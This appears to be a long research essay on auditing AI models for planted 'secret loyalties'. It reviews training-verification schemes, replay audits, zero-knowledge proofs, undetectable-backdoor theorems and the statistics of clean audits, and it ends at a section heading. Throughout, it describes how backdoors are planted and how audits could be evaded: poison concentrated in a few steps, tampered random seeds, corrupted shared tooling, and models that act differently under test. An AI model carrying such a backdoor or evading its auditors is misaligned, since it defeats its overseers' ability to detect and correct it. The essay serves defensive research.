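In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, which was meant to settle who owns a model. The trainer saves checkpoints along the way and records which data came between them. To check a claim of ownership, a verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training from the first to the second, and accepts if the result lands near enough. In the later form that Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe, the verifier computes

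error = ‖W′ − W₂‖ / average of ‖W′ − W₁‖ and ‖W₂ − W₁‖

where W₁ and W₂ are the two saved checkpoints, W′ is what the verifier got by retraining from W₁, and ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of weights. The error is therefore a fraction of the distance the weights travelled.

Within two years, researchers showed that a trainer could construct false records that passed, because the tolerance leaves room for fabrication and because the trainer chooses the starting weights and the data. Jia's team had also assumed a thief who wanted to use less computing power than honest training requires, but somebody hiding a loyalty might be willing to use more.

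Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud designed proof-of-training-data for that harder opponent. The trainer first hashes every example and derives a random seed from the hashes. The seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the examples, so changing one character in the dataset completely changes the order. This makes it very hard to find a second, innocent-looking dataset that would have led to the same weights.

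After training, the verifier tests whether each checkpoint really came from the data claimed for it. Models briefly do better on text they have just read than on similar text they have never seen, and the advantage fades as training moves on. For an example d and a checkpoint W, the verifier computes

M = average loss on unseen examples − loss on d

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. M should be highest at the first checkpoint after the model read d. If a trainer made up a checkpoint, or joined two different runs together, the pattern breaks. Testing 1% of the examples this way costs about 1.3% as much computing power as the training run. Choi and colleagues tried it on a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 that they trained themselves, and on published checkpoints of models with up to a billion weights.

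The memorisation test can't find examples the verifier was never told about, which are the ones that matter for a secret loyalty. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% extra data from GitHub to one stretch of training, the test didn't detect it. Repeating that stretch did reveal the addition, and an unusually large change in the weights showed which stretch to repeat. But they say their defences would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few places, and that the method can't yet detect inserted backdoors.

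Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, confirmed the weakness by experiment and proposed a different method. At every update, their system stores a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after, along with a hash of the data. It replays a random 1% of updates while training is still running. On models with up to 2.02 billion weights, this slowed training by a factor of at most 1.19 and caught undeclared additions that the 2023 method missed. But the system depends on a small sealed program that signs the records, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge what that program does. That assumption is reasonable for academics checking each other's papers, but harder to justify for a laboratory with very good engineers, or for a state that has recruited one of them.

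### Repeating a run exactly

Srivastava and colleagues got identical results from two different GPUs. The trainer calculates with twice as many digits as needed and rounds after each layer of the network, which removes most differences caused by hardware. Occasionally a value falls almost exactly between two rounded numbers, and one GPU rounds up while the other rounds down. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way where their results would otherwise differ.

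Both sides then hash the weights at regular intervals. If the final hashes differ, they use binary search to find the first checkpoint where the two runs differ, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints. A judge with little computing power can then repeat only the interval that ends at that checkpoint and see who is at fault.

The largest model in these tests was a 117-million-weight GPT-2, which the researchers only fine-tuned. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The log took up about 20 megabytes per step, although the auditor needed only around 20 of the recorded decisions. A dishonest trainer could choose the rounding directions to suit himself, but the possible models would all be nearly identical and come from the declared data. Srivastava and colleagues think this wouldn't let him insert a specific backdoor, but they leave a full analysis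 to later work.

An auditor with the same type of GPU and the same software can now repeat a training run exactly with fairly little computing overhead. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) repeated 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models of 7 to 14 billion weights and matched every one. With 7 billion weights, recording the run for this kind of repetition made it 13% to 50% slower, depending on the length of the texts.

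Getting the same answer on any hardware takes far more compute. Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn, a decentralised machine learning company, pretrained Open-1B, a model with 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens using 48 H100 GPUs. They say anyone can repeat any of its 80,957 training steps on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and get identical weights. To make this possible, they fixed the order of every addition and made the more capable chips imitate the least capable one. Crashes interrupted the run several times, and each restart let them check the repeated steps against the hashes recorded the first time.

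Donaghy and colleagues estimate that reproducible training takes about five times as long as optimised training, excluding the hash they computed at every step. Their speeds imply a factor of nearly seven with the hash included. One H100 would need about 15 minutes to repeat a typical step and more than two years to repeat them all. They therefore propose that many volunteers each check a few steps, which would leave any steps that no volunteer picks unchecked.

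### How many segments to repeat

Most schemes save money by repeating only a random sample. Suppose a trainer saved the run in 1,000 segments and altered k of them, and the auditor repeats s. The chance of catching at least one altered segment is

P = 1 − C(1000 − k, s) / C(1000, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s things from n. With 50 repeated segments, a single altered one is caught 5% of the time and sixty are caught 95.8% of the time.

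| Altered segments out of 1,000 | Chance that repeating 50 catches one | Segments to repeat for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 950 |
| 5 | 23% | about 450 |
| 10 | 40% | about 258 |
| 20 | 65% | about 138 |
| 60 | 96% | about 48 |

Checking a sample of training updates works well against a trainer who cheated throughout the run but badly against one who cheated once. At Liu and Sharma's 1% sampling rate, an auditor would catch at least one of 300 altered updates 95% of the time, but would miss a single altered update 99% of the time. They detected harmful amounts of poison almost every time in tests that spread it evenly over the run, but a trainer could concentrate it instead. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments would have filled less than a tenth of the 4.7 million tokens in a typical step of Open-1B's training. It is unclear whether a loyalty taught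 in one short stretch would survive the rest of training, and it may well not if the stretch came early.

A 5% chance of prison might still be enough to put off an employee, though probably not a foreign intelligence service.

The trainer must commit to the whole record before learning which segments the auditor will repeat. Otherwise, the trainer could clean up only those segments. Xia and colleagues' full design chooses the segments using a public source of random numbers that neither side controls, although their prototype generated its own.

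They also tried choosing suspicious steps to check, based on the trainer's reports of how much the loss and the weights changed. In tests on a 1.5-billion-weight model, this cut the auditing time by 49% and 67% when the trainer had quadrupled the learning rate (the size of the adjustments) at a few steps. When the trainer had skipped updates instead, it took 38% longer than random sampling, because the skipped steps didn't look unusual. A few extra training examples might not look unusual either, and the method relies on reports written by the trainer being audited.

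Repeating a tenth of the steps can take much more than a tenth of the training time. In one test on a 7-billion-weight model, Xia and colleagues' auditor picked ten of 100 steps and found a false report at the eighth one it checked. The audit took 145 seconds, against 363 for the training itself, because the auditor had to replay other steps from the last checkpoint to reach the ones it had picked.

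### Proof without showing the data

All of these methods require the company to show somebody its weights and data. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, would avoid that. A company could publish a commitment to its dataset, similar to a hash, and then prove that it got these weights by running the declared training procedure on that dataset. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), this would still reveal the training procedure, which companies may dislike because it is often a trade secret too.

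A valid proof covers every step, so auditors don't need to pick a sample of steps to check. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, for example, describes a proof system for fine-tuning in which an unapproved example, a skipped update or a changed setting would make the proof fail, except with negligible probability.

The problem is how long the proofs take to compute. In *zkDL* (2023), Haochen Sun and colleagues presented what they call the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training. Liu and Sharma report that it takes just under a second per update for a network with 10 million weights. For a network of that size, a 2024 system by Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues takes 22 minutes for one update on 16 images, according to Srivastava and colleagues, or about 15 minutes, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). At 15 minutes per update, proving a run with as many updates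 as Open-1B's would take over two years, even though the network is 160 times smaller than Open-1B.

Researchers have responded by proving narrower claims. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that a model produced a given answer, proofs that every training step was done correctly, and proofs of some property of the finished model. Liang and colleagues' system belongs to the last group, though its name refers to training. The company commits to its weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the company proves how well the committed model scores on them. This took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, counting only the main operations.

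Such a proof would let an outsider test a confidential model and know that the company hadn't swapped in another one or adjusted it to the questions. It gives no evidence about how the model was made, so a narrow loyalty would be as easy to miss as in any other test of the model's answers.

Some cryptographers are more hopeful about proving large training runs. Liu and Sharma cite a June 2026 paper by Pierre Peigné and colleagues titled *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. Nobody in the work described here has yet proved a training run for a model anywhere near frontier size.

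### Hardware that signs what it ran

Attested hardware, which Spoczynski and colleagues propose using for training records, is much faster. The fine-tuning system they cite loses less than 10% of its speed. The chip uses a built-in key to sign a statement of which program it ran, and the signature can also cover the hash of the data.

An auditor who relies on attested hardware has to trust the chip's maker and the secrecy of the keys. Srivastava and colleagues point out that the guarantee is lost if an attacker extracts the key from even one GPU. Cloud customers use such hardware to protect themselves from the cloud provider, who owns the machines. A laboratory suspected of planting a loyalty is in the provider's position, with physical access to thousands of chips and plenty of time to attack them. The auditor can hedge by also repeating a sample of the training steps, as in AFTUNE, a 2026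 system that Xia and colleagues describe.

| Scheme | Largest language model tested | Cost | What the auditor has to rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-training-data (Choi and colleagues) | 124 million weights trained; up to 1 billion from published checkpoints | About 1.3% of training, plus any repeated segments | No small undeclared additions |
| Recorded rounding (Srivastava and colleagues) | 117 million | Training 1.2–1.4 times as long, auditing 1.3–1.7 times | At least one honest auditor |
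| Signed record with random replay (Liu and Sharma) | 2.02 billion | Training up to 1.19 times as long | A sealed program the trainer can't forge |
| Exact replay on matching hardware (Xia and colleagues) | 14 billion | Training 13–50% slower at 7 billion | The size of the random sample |
| Exact replay on any hardware (Donaghy and colleagues) | 1.61 billion, complete pretraining | Training about 5 times as expensive | Somebody checking every step |

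### What outsiders can repeat today

A few developers publish enough for an outsider to try re-running their training. The OLMo models and those of Marin, an open community project, come with their weights, data and training recipes. An outsider with enough GPUs could follow either recipe and get a similar model, but not an identical one, because neither project fixed the order of its arithmetic across hardware. An exact comparison would therefore fail even if both sides were honest.

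Repeating only part of a run is more manageable. Xiao and Aranguri repeated the last stage of OLMo 2's training with suspect examples removed, to see whether a fault went away. Repeating that stage with nothing removed would show whether the published examples account for the released model's behaviour. If the released model favoured somebody and several faithful repeats did not, that would be strong evidence of something undeclared. However, this test would work only if the loyalty showed in the model's behaviour and the auditor knew where to look.

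With Open-1B, an outsider doesn't need to know the purpose of undeclared data, since any effect it has on the weights breaks the match. The published audit program covers only pretraining, and the model is weak. It averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2's 1B model, which was trained on ten times as much text.

### Frontier runs and live tools

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Open-1B took about 4.5 × 10²¹, judging by the speeds Donaghy and colleagues report, so a run at the legal threshold is some 22,000 times larger. If ordinary software uses H100s at 40% of their peak speed, as it did in their tests on one machine, 10²⁶ operations would take 100,000 of them about a month. Making the run repeatable on any hardware would extend that to about five months, a delay no company would accept voluntarily.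 Companies might more plausibly accept the 13% to 50% slowdown for repeatability on matching hardware, but nobody has shown publicly that this range holds for clusters of that size.

Repeating a random 5% of that run would take 1,000 GPUs nearly five months. A government could afford this, but most auditors could not.

Fine-tuning is a better stage to re-run than pretraining because it uses much less computing power in many models and is where an insider is most likely to act. An auditor could repeat all of fine-tuning exactly and sample the rest of training. Repeating fine-tuning shows only that the fine-tuned model follows from the pretrained checkpoint, so a loyalty already in the checkpoint would remain.

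Reinforcement learning makes a training run harder to re-run or prove, because in modern systems the model searches the web, runs code and talks with other AI agents as it attempts tasks. A web page may have changed by the time an auditor requests it again. Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning from their method because nobody can fix the training data in advance.

The company could record every tool reply, along with the model's random choices and the scores. An auditor could then check that the recorded attempts and scores lead to the released weights and, with the right checkpoint, that the model would have written those attempts when given those replies. But the auditor could not check that a web page contained the recorded text that day. If an insider controlled a tool that the model consulted thousands of times, the tool's replies would appear in the log as ordinary inputs.

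### Poison in the declared inputs

A perfect repetition shows that the weights follow from the declared data and code. If the data contains examples planted to create a loyalty, the auditor's copy will learn the same loyalty. Xia and colleagues explicitly leave declared harmful data out of the scope of their audit. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that auditing doesn't remove biases, but they go too far in adding that it lets an auditor be certain which biases may be present. The auditor can be certain only of which documents the model was trained on, and Open-1B's were drawn from a collection of 332 million.

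Donaghy and colleagues describe no check of that collection for planted text. They took four public datasets, relied on the quality filters of the datasets' creators, and added three more: one for educational quality, one for file size and licence, and one for empty documents. One of the four datasets is public computer code, the kind of source in which Pliny the Liberator planted his text for DeepSeek. If somebody had put 250 poisoned documents into one of these datasets, every volunteer's replay would still match.

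Repeating the training run exactly still makes the rest of the auditor's work more useful. An auditor learns little from searching the declared data if the company may have trained on something else. Once a replay has ruled that out, any planted examples must be in the files the auditor has.

Software developers have dealt with a similar problem. Projects such as Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, have reorganised much of their software so that anyone who compiles the published source code (translates it into a runnable program) gets a file identical to the official one. These reproducible builds reveal tampering with the machine that does the compiling. Finding malicious lines in the source code itself still requires somebody to read it. A competent programmer can in principle work out what a line of code does, but nobody can read a training example and work out what it will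 do to a model.

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson described a backdoor that could not be found by reading the source code. He altered a compiler, the program that translates source code, so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the login program. He also made it add both alterations whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then delete both alterations from the source code, and every new compiler built with the altered one would still contain them.

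The auditing software could be similarly corrupt. Everybody who checks Open-1B uses RepOps, Gensyn's own library, which the company also used for training and describes as proprietary. A flaw hidden in it would affect training and checking equally, so the hashes would still match. The remedy is a second, independently written program that gives the same results. Hawkeye, a 2026 system cited by Xia and colleagues, makes some progress toward this by reproducing an NVIDIA GPU's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor.

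A model that writes training data for its successor is a closer parallel to Thompson's compiler. The data can look clean, as the number lists did in the subliminal learning experiments, and a replay that starts from the finished data will reproduce whatever the older model passed on. David A. Wheeler developed a defense against Thompson's attack in the 2000s. An engineer compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the final file with the suspect one. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the two files are identical.

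That test depends on two untampered compilers interpreting the source code the same way. Two untampered language models asked to write the same training data will write different text, and the successors trained on it will have different weights. An auditor could have an unrelated model write the data, train a second successor on it, and compare how the two successors behave towards a list of possible principals. But the auditor could no longer check for an exact match, and would again have to look for favouritism in the models' answers and internals.

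## What theory says about undetectable behaviour and clean audits

Better tools may help auditors find favouritism in a model's answers and internals, but some behaviour could be undetectable with any tool. Cryptographers have studied this limit for ordinary backdoors, and in 2022 they proved that some will escape every test an auditor could realistically run.

### The 2022 theorem

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The model is accurate, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, such as to the last digits of the amount. The bank wants to know whether its model can be manipulated this way.

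"Undetectable" is formally defined by comparison with the model that honest training would have produced. Black-box undetectability means that no efficient program without the key can find even one input on which the two models differ. White-box undetectability means that no efficient program can tell the two models apart, even with all the weights and the training data. A program is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible key.

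The black-box theorem applies to any model and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography needs the same assumption.

The white-box theorem covers much less, applying only to two kinds of small network with a single hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and fixed during training. For one kind, the proof assumes that certain problems about grids of points in many dimensions are hard to solve, an assumption also used in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. For the other, it assumes that a certain faint pattern in noisy data is hard to find.

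The black-box theorem doesn't rule out detecting the backdoor in the weights. An auditor with white-box access might notice that something odd had been added to the model, but still couldn't produce an input that triggers it. The finding would often be enough to stop a release.

The white-box theorem shows a weakness in auditing a model by re-running its training. The attacker in the proof uses the declared procedure on the declared data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a replay that reuses those numbers would match perfectly. The auditor therefore has to control where the random numbers come from. Choi and colleagues' scheme, which derives the seed from hashes of the training data, takes most of that control away from the trainer.

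### How far the result reaches ordinary models

Frontier models have many layers, and developers train all of them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call their white-box result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive the training that normally follows random initialization.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the white-box result to networks with many layers. Their guarantee is also stronger in one way: the tampered and honest models are so alike statistically that even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell them apart. They need three conditions:

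- The first layer is random, stays fixed and compresses the input.
- The later layers never turn a small difference into a very large one, or the reverse.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

Text meets the last condition, but developers of language models normally train the first layer too. The backdoor lets its owner find pairs of different inputs that the model treats as nearly identical. This might get a forbidden image past a filter, but it doesn't make the model loyal to anyone.

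Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a 2024 extension to a class of language models. It relies on obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can work out how it operates, and known obfuscation methods are far too inefficient to use. Even the honest models in that proof have to contain obfuscated programs, so they are poor stand-ins for real models.

In an October 2026 reply, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko considers the more familiar attack, in which an attacker plants training examples and ordinary training installs the backdoor. Kaneko points out that the model has to learn from examples which inputs should trigger the backdoor. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore run the same training method and recover the trigger condition. If the condition is too hard for the defender to learn this way, it is also too hard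 for the model, and the backdoor won't work.

In Kaneko's tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the secret condition was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard to learn.

This result would help a company that had already caught a secret loyalty in action, because it could use the known cases to map what else activates the loyalty. It would help much less before that, because the defender needs examples marked as activating the behaviour or not. The guarantee requires as many examples as the attacker used, about 60,000 for Lamerton and Roger's loyalty. The proof covers recovering the condition that activates the behaviour, not detecting that such a condition exists. It also leaves out attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights, so it doesn't apply to an insider who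 can replace a model.

### When a defender can win

In 2024 Paul Christiano and three co-authors asked what would have to be true for defence to work. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, set up a game with four steps:

1. The attacker chooses an honest model and the distribution of inputs it will face.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
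3. The attacker builds a second model that behaves differently on the trigger but agrees with the honest one on all but a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest model with a random input, or the altered model with the trigger, and has to say which.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best guaranteed chance of winning is roughly

1 − (a constant) × V × ε

or one half, if that is higher. V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of models is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a model giving every possible pattern of yes and no answers.

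The defender wins by training fresh models on the suspect model's answers to random inputs. If the trigger is rare, those inputs almost never contain it, so the fresh models learn the normal behaviour. The defender then compares the fresh models' majority vote on the suspicious input with the suspect model's answer. Here a rare trigger helps the defender, who already has the suspicious input and doesn't have to search for it.

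The guarantee is weak for frontier models. The VC dimension of a neural network is typically at least on the order of its number of weights, so for a model with a trillion weights the guarantee would cover only triggers rarer than about one input in a trillion. The strategy in the proof also takes far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues show that, with realistic limits on computing, defence is feasible whenever the class of models is efficiently learnable and, under cryptographic assumptions, infeasible for classes rich enough to contain obfuscated programs. They also found that defence is much easier than learning for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, because the defender only has to check whether the input led down an unusually long branch.

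The game fits monitoring of a deployed model better than it fits an audit before release. A monitor that reads only prompts and answers may also be limited in what it can catch. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows, again under cryptographic assumptions, that some harmful prompts and answers will get past any efficient filter outside the model.

The least realistic rule is that the trigger is random, since someone planting a loyalty would choose the principal and the circumstances. Christiano and colleagues need this rule because, if the attacker chose everything, the defender could not tell which of the two models was the original. An auditor without an untampered copy of a frontier model has much the same problem. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the training process, including the data, might help even against an obfuscated model,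 and they want future work to give the defender that information.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove that, except in very small problems, no detector can work against every attacker without some assumption about what the attacker wants or does. Some detectors can still work in specific settings. For secret loyalties, a list of likely principals is one such assumption.

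### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that cleans a model whether or not it has a backdoor, and compares this to people washing their hands without knowing whether there are germs on them.

They illustrate it with a faulty calculator that gives wrong answers to 15% of sums. To add 17 and 25 safely, a user picks a random number, say 60, and asks for 17 + 60, 25 − 60, and the sum of the two results. Each question looks random, so a fault aimed at 17 + 25 isn't triggered. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

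The method depends on a known rule that links the answer to one question with the answers to others. It requires no assumptions about the suspect model, but the proofs cover only tasks whose correct answers lie close to a linear or polynomial formula, or to a class of simple yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. One motivating example is a tax authority whose model secretly clears a list of favoured people, which is close to a secret loyalty. But nobody has a formula for which tax returns are honest or which contractor should repair a bridge, so the method can't yet clean a general-purpose model.

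### Whether broad loyalties can be undetectable

A backdoored model that is undetectable in the 2022 sense must be as accurate as an honest one, so the inputs that trigger the backdoor must make up a vanishingly small share of ordinary inputs. A loyalty active in many everyday situations can't meet this requirement, because anyone with the honest model could ask both models ordinary questions and count the differences.

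Vishal Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a preprint, works out how many questions that takes. If a share ε of test conversations activates the behaviour, an auditor who wants a chance of at most η of missing it needs

m ≥ ln(1/η) / ε

randomly chosen conversations. For a 5% chance of missing it, that is about 3/ε. The table applies this to a model that has a billion conversations after release, and assumes that the auditor recognises the loyalty on sight.

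| Share of conversations that activate the loyalty | Test conversations for a 95% chance of meeting one | Activations in a billion real conversations | Chance that 100,000 test conversations include none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 100 million | practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 million | practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 100 | 99% |
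| Only with a random 20-letter password | about 6 × 10²⁸ | as many as the password's owner wants | practically 100% |

Each additional use of a loyalty therefore increases the attacker's risk of exposure. If an auditor checks a random fraction f of real conversations and the model acts on the loyalty K times in total, the chance that the auditor sees none of those acts is about e^(−fK). An auditor who checks one conversation in a thousand will almost certainly see at least one of 10,000 acts, but has a 37% chance of missing all of 1,000. The chance of missing a single act, which might be all the principal needs, is 99.9%.

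The trade-off concerns the range of inputs that activate the loyalty, and the range of actions the model can then take makes little difference. A model that could do anything for its principal, but only after receiving a password, would be as hard to expose through its answers as one that could give only a single fixed response to that password.

A clean audit is also weaker evidence if the model can tell tests from real use. Srivastava's framework accounts for this by giving the trigger separate frequencies in testing and deployment. A loyalty could be active in half of all real conversations but only one test in a million, and the auditor's chance of detecting it would depend on the one-in-a-million rate. Sampling real conversations avoids the problem but sacrifices some user privacy.

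The proofs provide an honest model for comparison. Without one, a broad loyalty might show up clearly in the statistics as a slight preference and still look like an ordinary quirk of training.

Some narrow loyalties are easier for an auditor to detect than others. The cryptographic guarantees of undetectability require someone to supply a secret along with the input. A model that has to spot opportunities to help its principal unprompted can't depend on a secret, so it must act in situations that an auditor can recreate. Srivastava proves that choosing questions cleverly doesn't help an auditor in the worst case, where the inputs that activate the behaviour are scattered as if at random. The inputs that activate a loyalty to a politician wouldn't be scattered this way, because they would have to relate to his interests.

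### What a clean audit is worth

Ruling out a secret loyalty can be much harder than confirming one. In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) study a similar question, whether a language model will leak a secret in response to any prompt in a given set. A leaking prompt is quick to check once someone finds it. Deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so every known method requires, in the worst case, a search that grows exponentially with the length of the prompt. Ruling out leaks becomes practical for some heavily simplified models, but frontier models don't fit those simplifications.

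Agents that act over many steps raise a similar problem. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (2026) finds that auditing such agents can be exponentially hard when many ways of behaving score almost equally well and differ only in rare situations. It also proves that training the agent towards one standard pattern of behaviour can reduce the difficulty, so a developer could use training to make a model easier to audit.

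Since no audit can certify a frontier model, a clean result can only lower the probability of a loyalty. The formula used earlier for the lack of confirmed cases shows by how much, with p now the probability before the audit and d the share of loyalties that the audit would detect. If there are no false alarms, the probability after a clean result is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 models have a secret loyalty, so p is 1%. An audit that detects 10% of loyalties catches 10 of these models and passes the other 9,990, of which 90 (0.90%) have a secret loyalty. An audit that detects 90% catches 90 and passes 9,910, of which 10 (0.10%) have a secret loyalty.

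| Probability before the audit | After a clean audit, d = 10% | d = 50% | d = 90% | d = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.90% | 0.50% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 0.52% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 18% | 11% | 2.4% | 0.25% |

False alarms hardly affect these figures. If the audit wrongly flags 3% of honest models, the figure in the first row still rounds to 0.10%. How people respond to a flag matters much more. If an audit flags 90% of loyal models and managers dismiss half of those flags as quirks, d is effectively 45%.

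How much a clean audit should lower p, the probability that a model has a secret loyalty, depends on d, the probability that the audit would detect one. Researchers can measure d only on test models. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, d was zero for auditors who didn't have the principal's name, so a clean result from such an audit does not change p.

A high d may not hold against a real attacker. If an audit always detects nine of ten kinds of loyalty and never detects the tenth, d is 90% across all ten. But an insider who has read the audit plan will choose the tenth kind, for which d is zero. If half of the possible attackers are that well informed, d is 45%, and a clean audit lowers a 1% probability of a secret loyalty only to about 0.55%.

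### When several methods add up

Using several methods raises d if they miss different loyalties. When the misses are independent, the chance that all the methods miss is the product

(1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × (1 − d₃) × …

Three independent methods that each catch half of all loyalties would together miss one in eight. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an example of how much such estimates depend on independence. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail in one case in ten billion if they were independent, but in one case in ten if their failures always coincided.

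Real methods fall somewhere in between. The value of a second method depends on how many loyalties it catches that the first one missed. In the table, each of the two methods detects half of all loyalties, and the starting probability of a loyalty is 1%.

| Share of the first method's misses that the second catches | Combined d | Probability after both come back clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (they miss the same loyalties) | 50% | 0.50% |
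| 10% | 55% | 0.45% |
| 50% (independent) | 75% | 0.25% |
| 100% (each catches what the other misses) | 100% | 0% |

A weak method that catches different loyalties can therefore be more useful than a strong one that repeats an earlier test. Repeating a black-box audit with a second set of similar questions adds little if neither set mentions the politician the model is loyal to. Looking for odd sparse autoencoder features during the same conversations may also fail, because the loyalty might be dormant in all of them. Auditors could instead ask the model about each possible beneficiary by name and run a lie detector on its answers. This doesn't require triggering the loyalty, so it could catch some loyalties that the other two methods miss.

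Methods that examine how the model was made fail for other reasons. A search of the training data finds nothing if an insider trained a substitute model elsewhere, but an audit of the deployed weights could still expose the substitute. An exact replay of training and a data search complement each other especially well, since neither is much use alone against an attacker who can choose where to hide the poison.

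There is little evidence on how often audit methods fail together. Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for making models safe and tentatively concluded that many shared the same weaknesses, but they did not include evaluations. AuditBench's results may point to the same problem, because on its hardest group of models none of the tools did much better than plain conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues ran every tool on the same 56 models, so researchers could count the models on which every tool failed.

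Audits that look separate can also depend on the same AI model. A company might use a single model to filter the training data, question the new model and score the transcripts. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that software has the same problem. When AI systems from the same source write, defend and test a program, a flaw that the first system can't detect is likely to get past the others too. If the shared model had a secret loyalty of its own, the checks could all fail at once.

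An attacker who controls or understands every method causes the same kind of joint failure. Suppose there is a probability q of such an attacker, and that the methods are otherwise independent. The chance that they all miss is

q + (1 − q) × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × …

Even if q, the chance that one attacker defeats all ten of Dung and Mai's safeguards, is only 1%, that is far higher than the one in ten billion calculated by assuming the safeguards fail independently. Adding an eleventh safeguard that the same attacker could defeat would change almost nothing, but adding one run by people the attacker can't reach would lower q.

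## Who can audit a laboratory whose leaders are among the suspects

An extra check on a model is most useful when the attacker can't influence the people who carry it out. If the attacker is the company's chief executive, most of the people who check frontier models today don't meet that condition. The company chooses its outside evaluators, decides what they may see and keeps the logs they would consult. An executive who planted a loyalty might only need to narrow the auditors' assignment, while an engineer would have to deceive them.

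Leaders also decide what happens after an audit. Pistillo and colleagues report that senior staff, including chief scientists and chief executives, and safety committees make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. An auditor who found signs that a model was loyal to the chief executive could end up reporting them to that executive, or to someone whose job depends on the executive.

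### The access an auditor needs

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors can't rigorously audit a model from its answers alone. A model accepts far too many inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss backdoors. They also can't study the model separately from the filters around it. And a developer who knows about the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. An executive could use this to hide a secret loyalty.

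Casper and his co-authors recommend white-box access and "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, source code, documents and results of the company's internal tests. With these, an auditor can trace a problem to a particular dataset or decision. A company could protect its trade secrets by letting auditors run any test on the weights through an interface that prevents copying, or by having them work at a secure site.

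*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the milder case that black-box access is the least an informative audit needs. Such access gives concrete evidence about the specific system, lets auditors easily repeat their questions, and carries fewer risks than stronger access. The two positions are compatible, since the minimum may still be too little. But the paper also claims that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice, which isn't true of a model that recognises tests and behaves differently during them.

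| Evidence | What an auditor looking for a loyalty must be able to do | How a hostile executive could spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Question the model as users meet it, system prompt included, with questions the company hasn't seen | Supply a different checkpoint from the one in use |
| Weights and activations | Run any tool on them, retrain copies and compare earlier checkpoints | Withhold the checkpoint from before the change |
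| Training data | Search all of it, including fine-tuning data and text written by other models | Leave a dataset off the list |
| Logs | Compare them with a copy held outside the company | Rewrite the only copy |
| Staff | Talk privately to people the auditor has chosen | Approve the list of interviewees, or punish people who talk |

An auditor can use some of these to check others, for example by re-running part of the training to test the list of datasets. Staff are harder to replace because often only the people who chose the data can explain why it favours somebody.

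### Evaluators inside the companies

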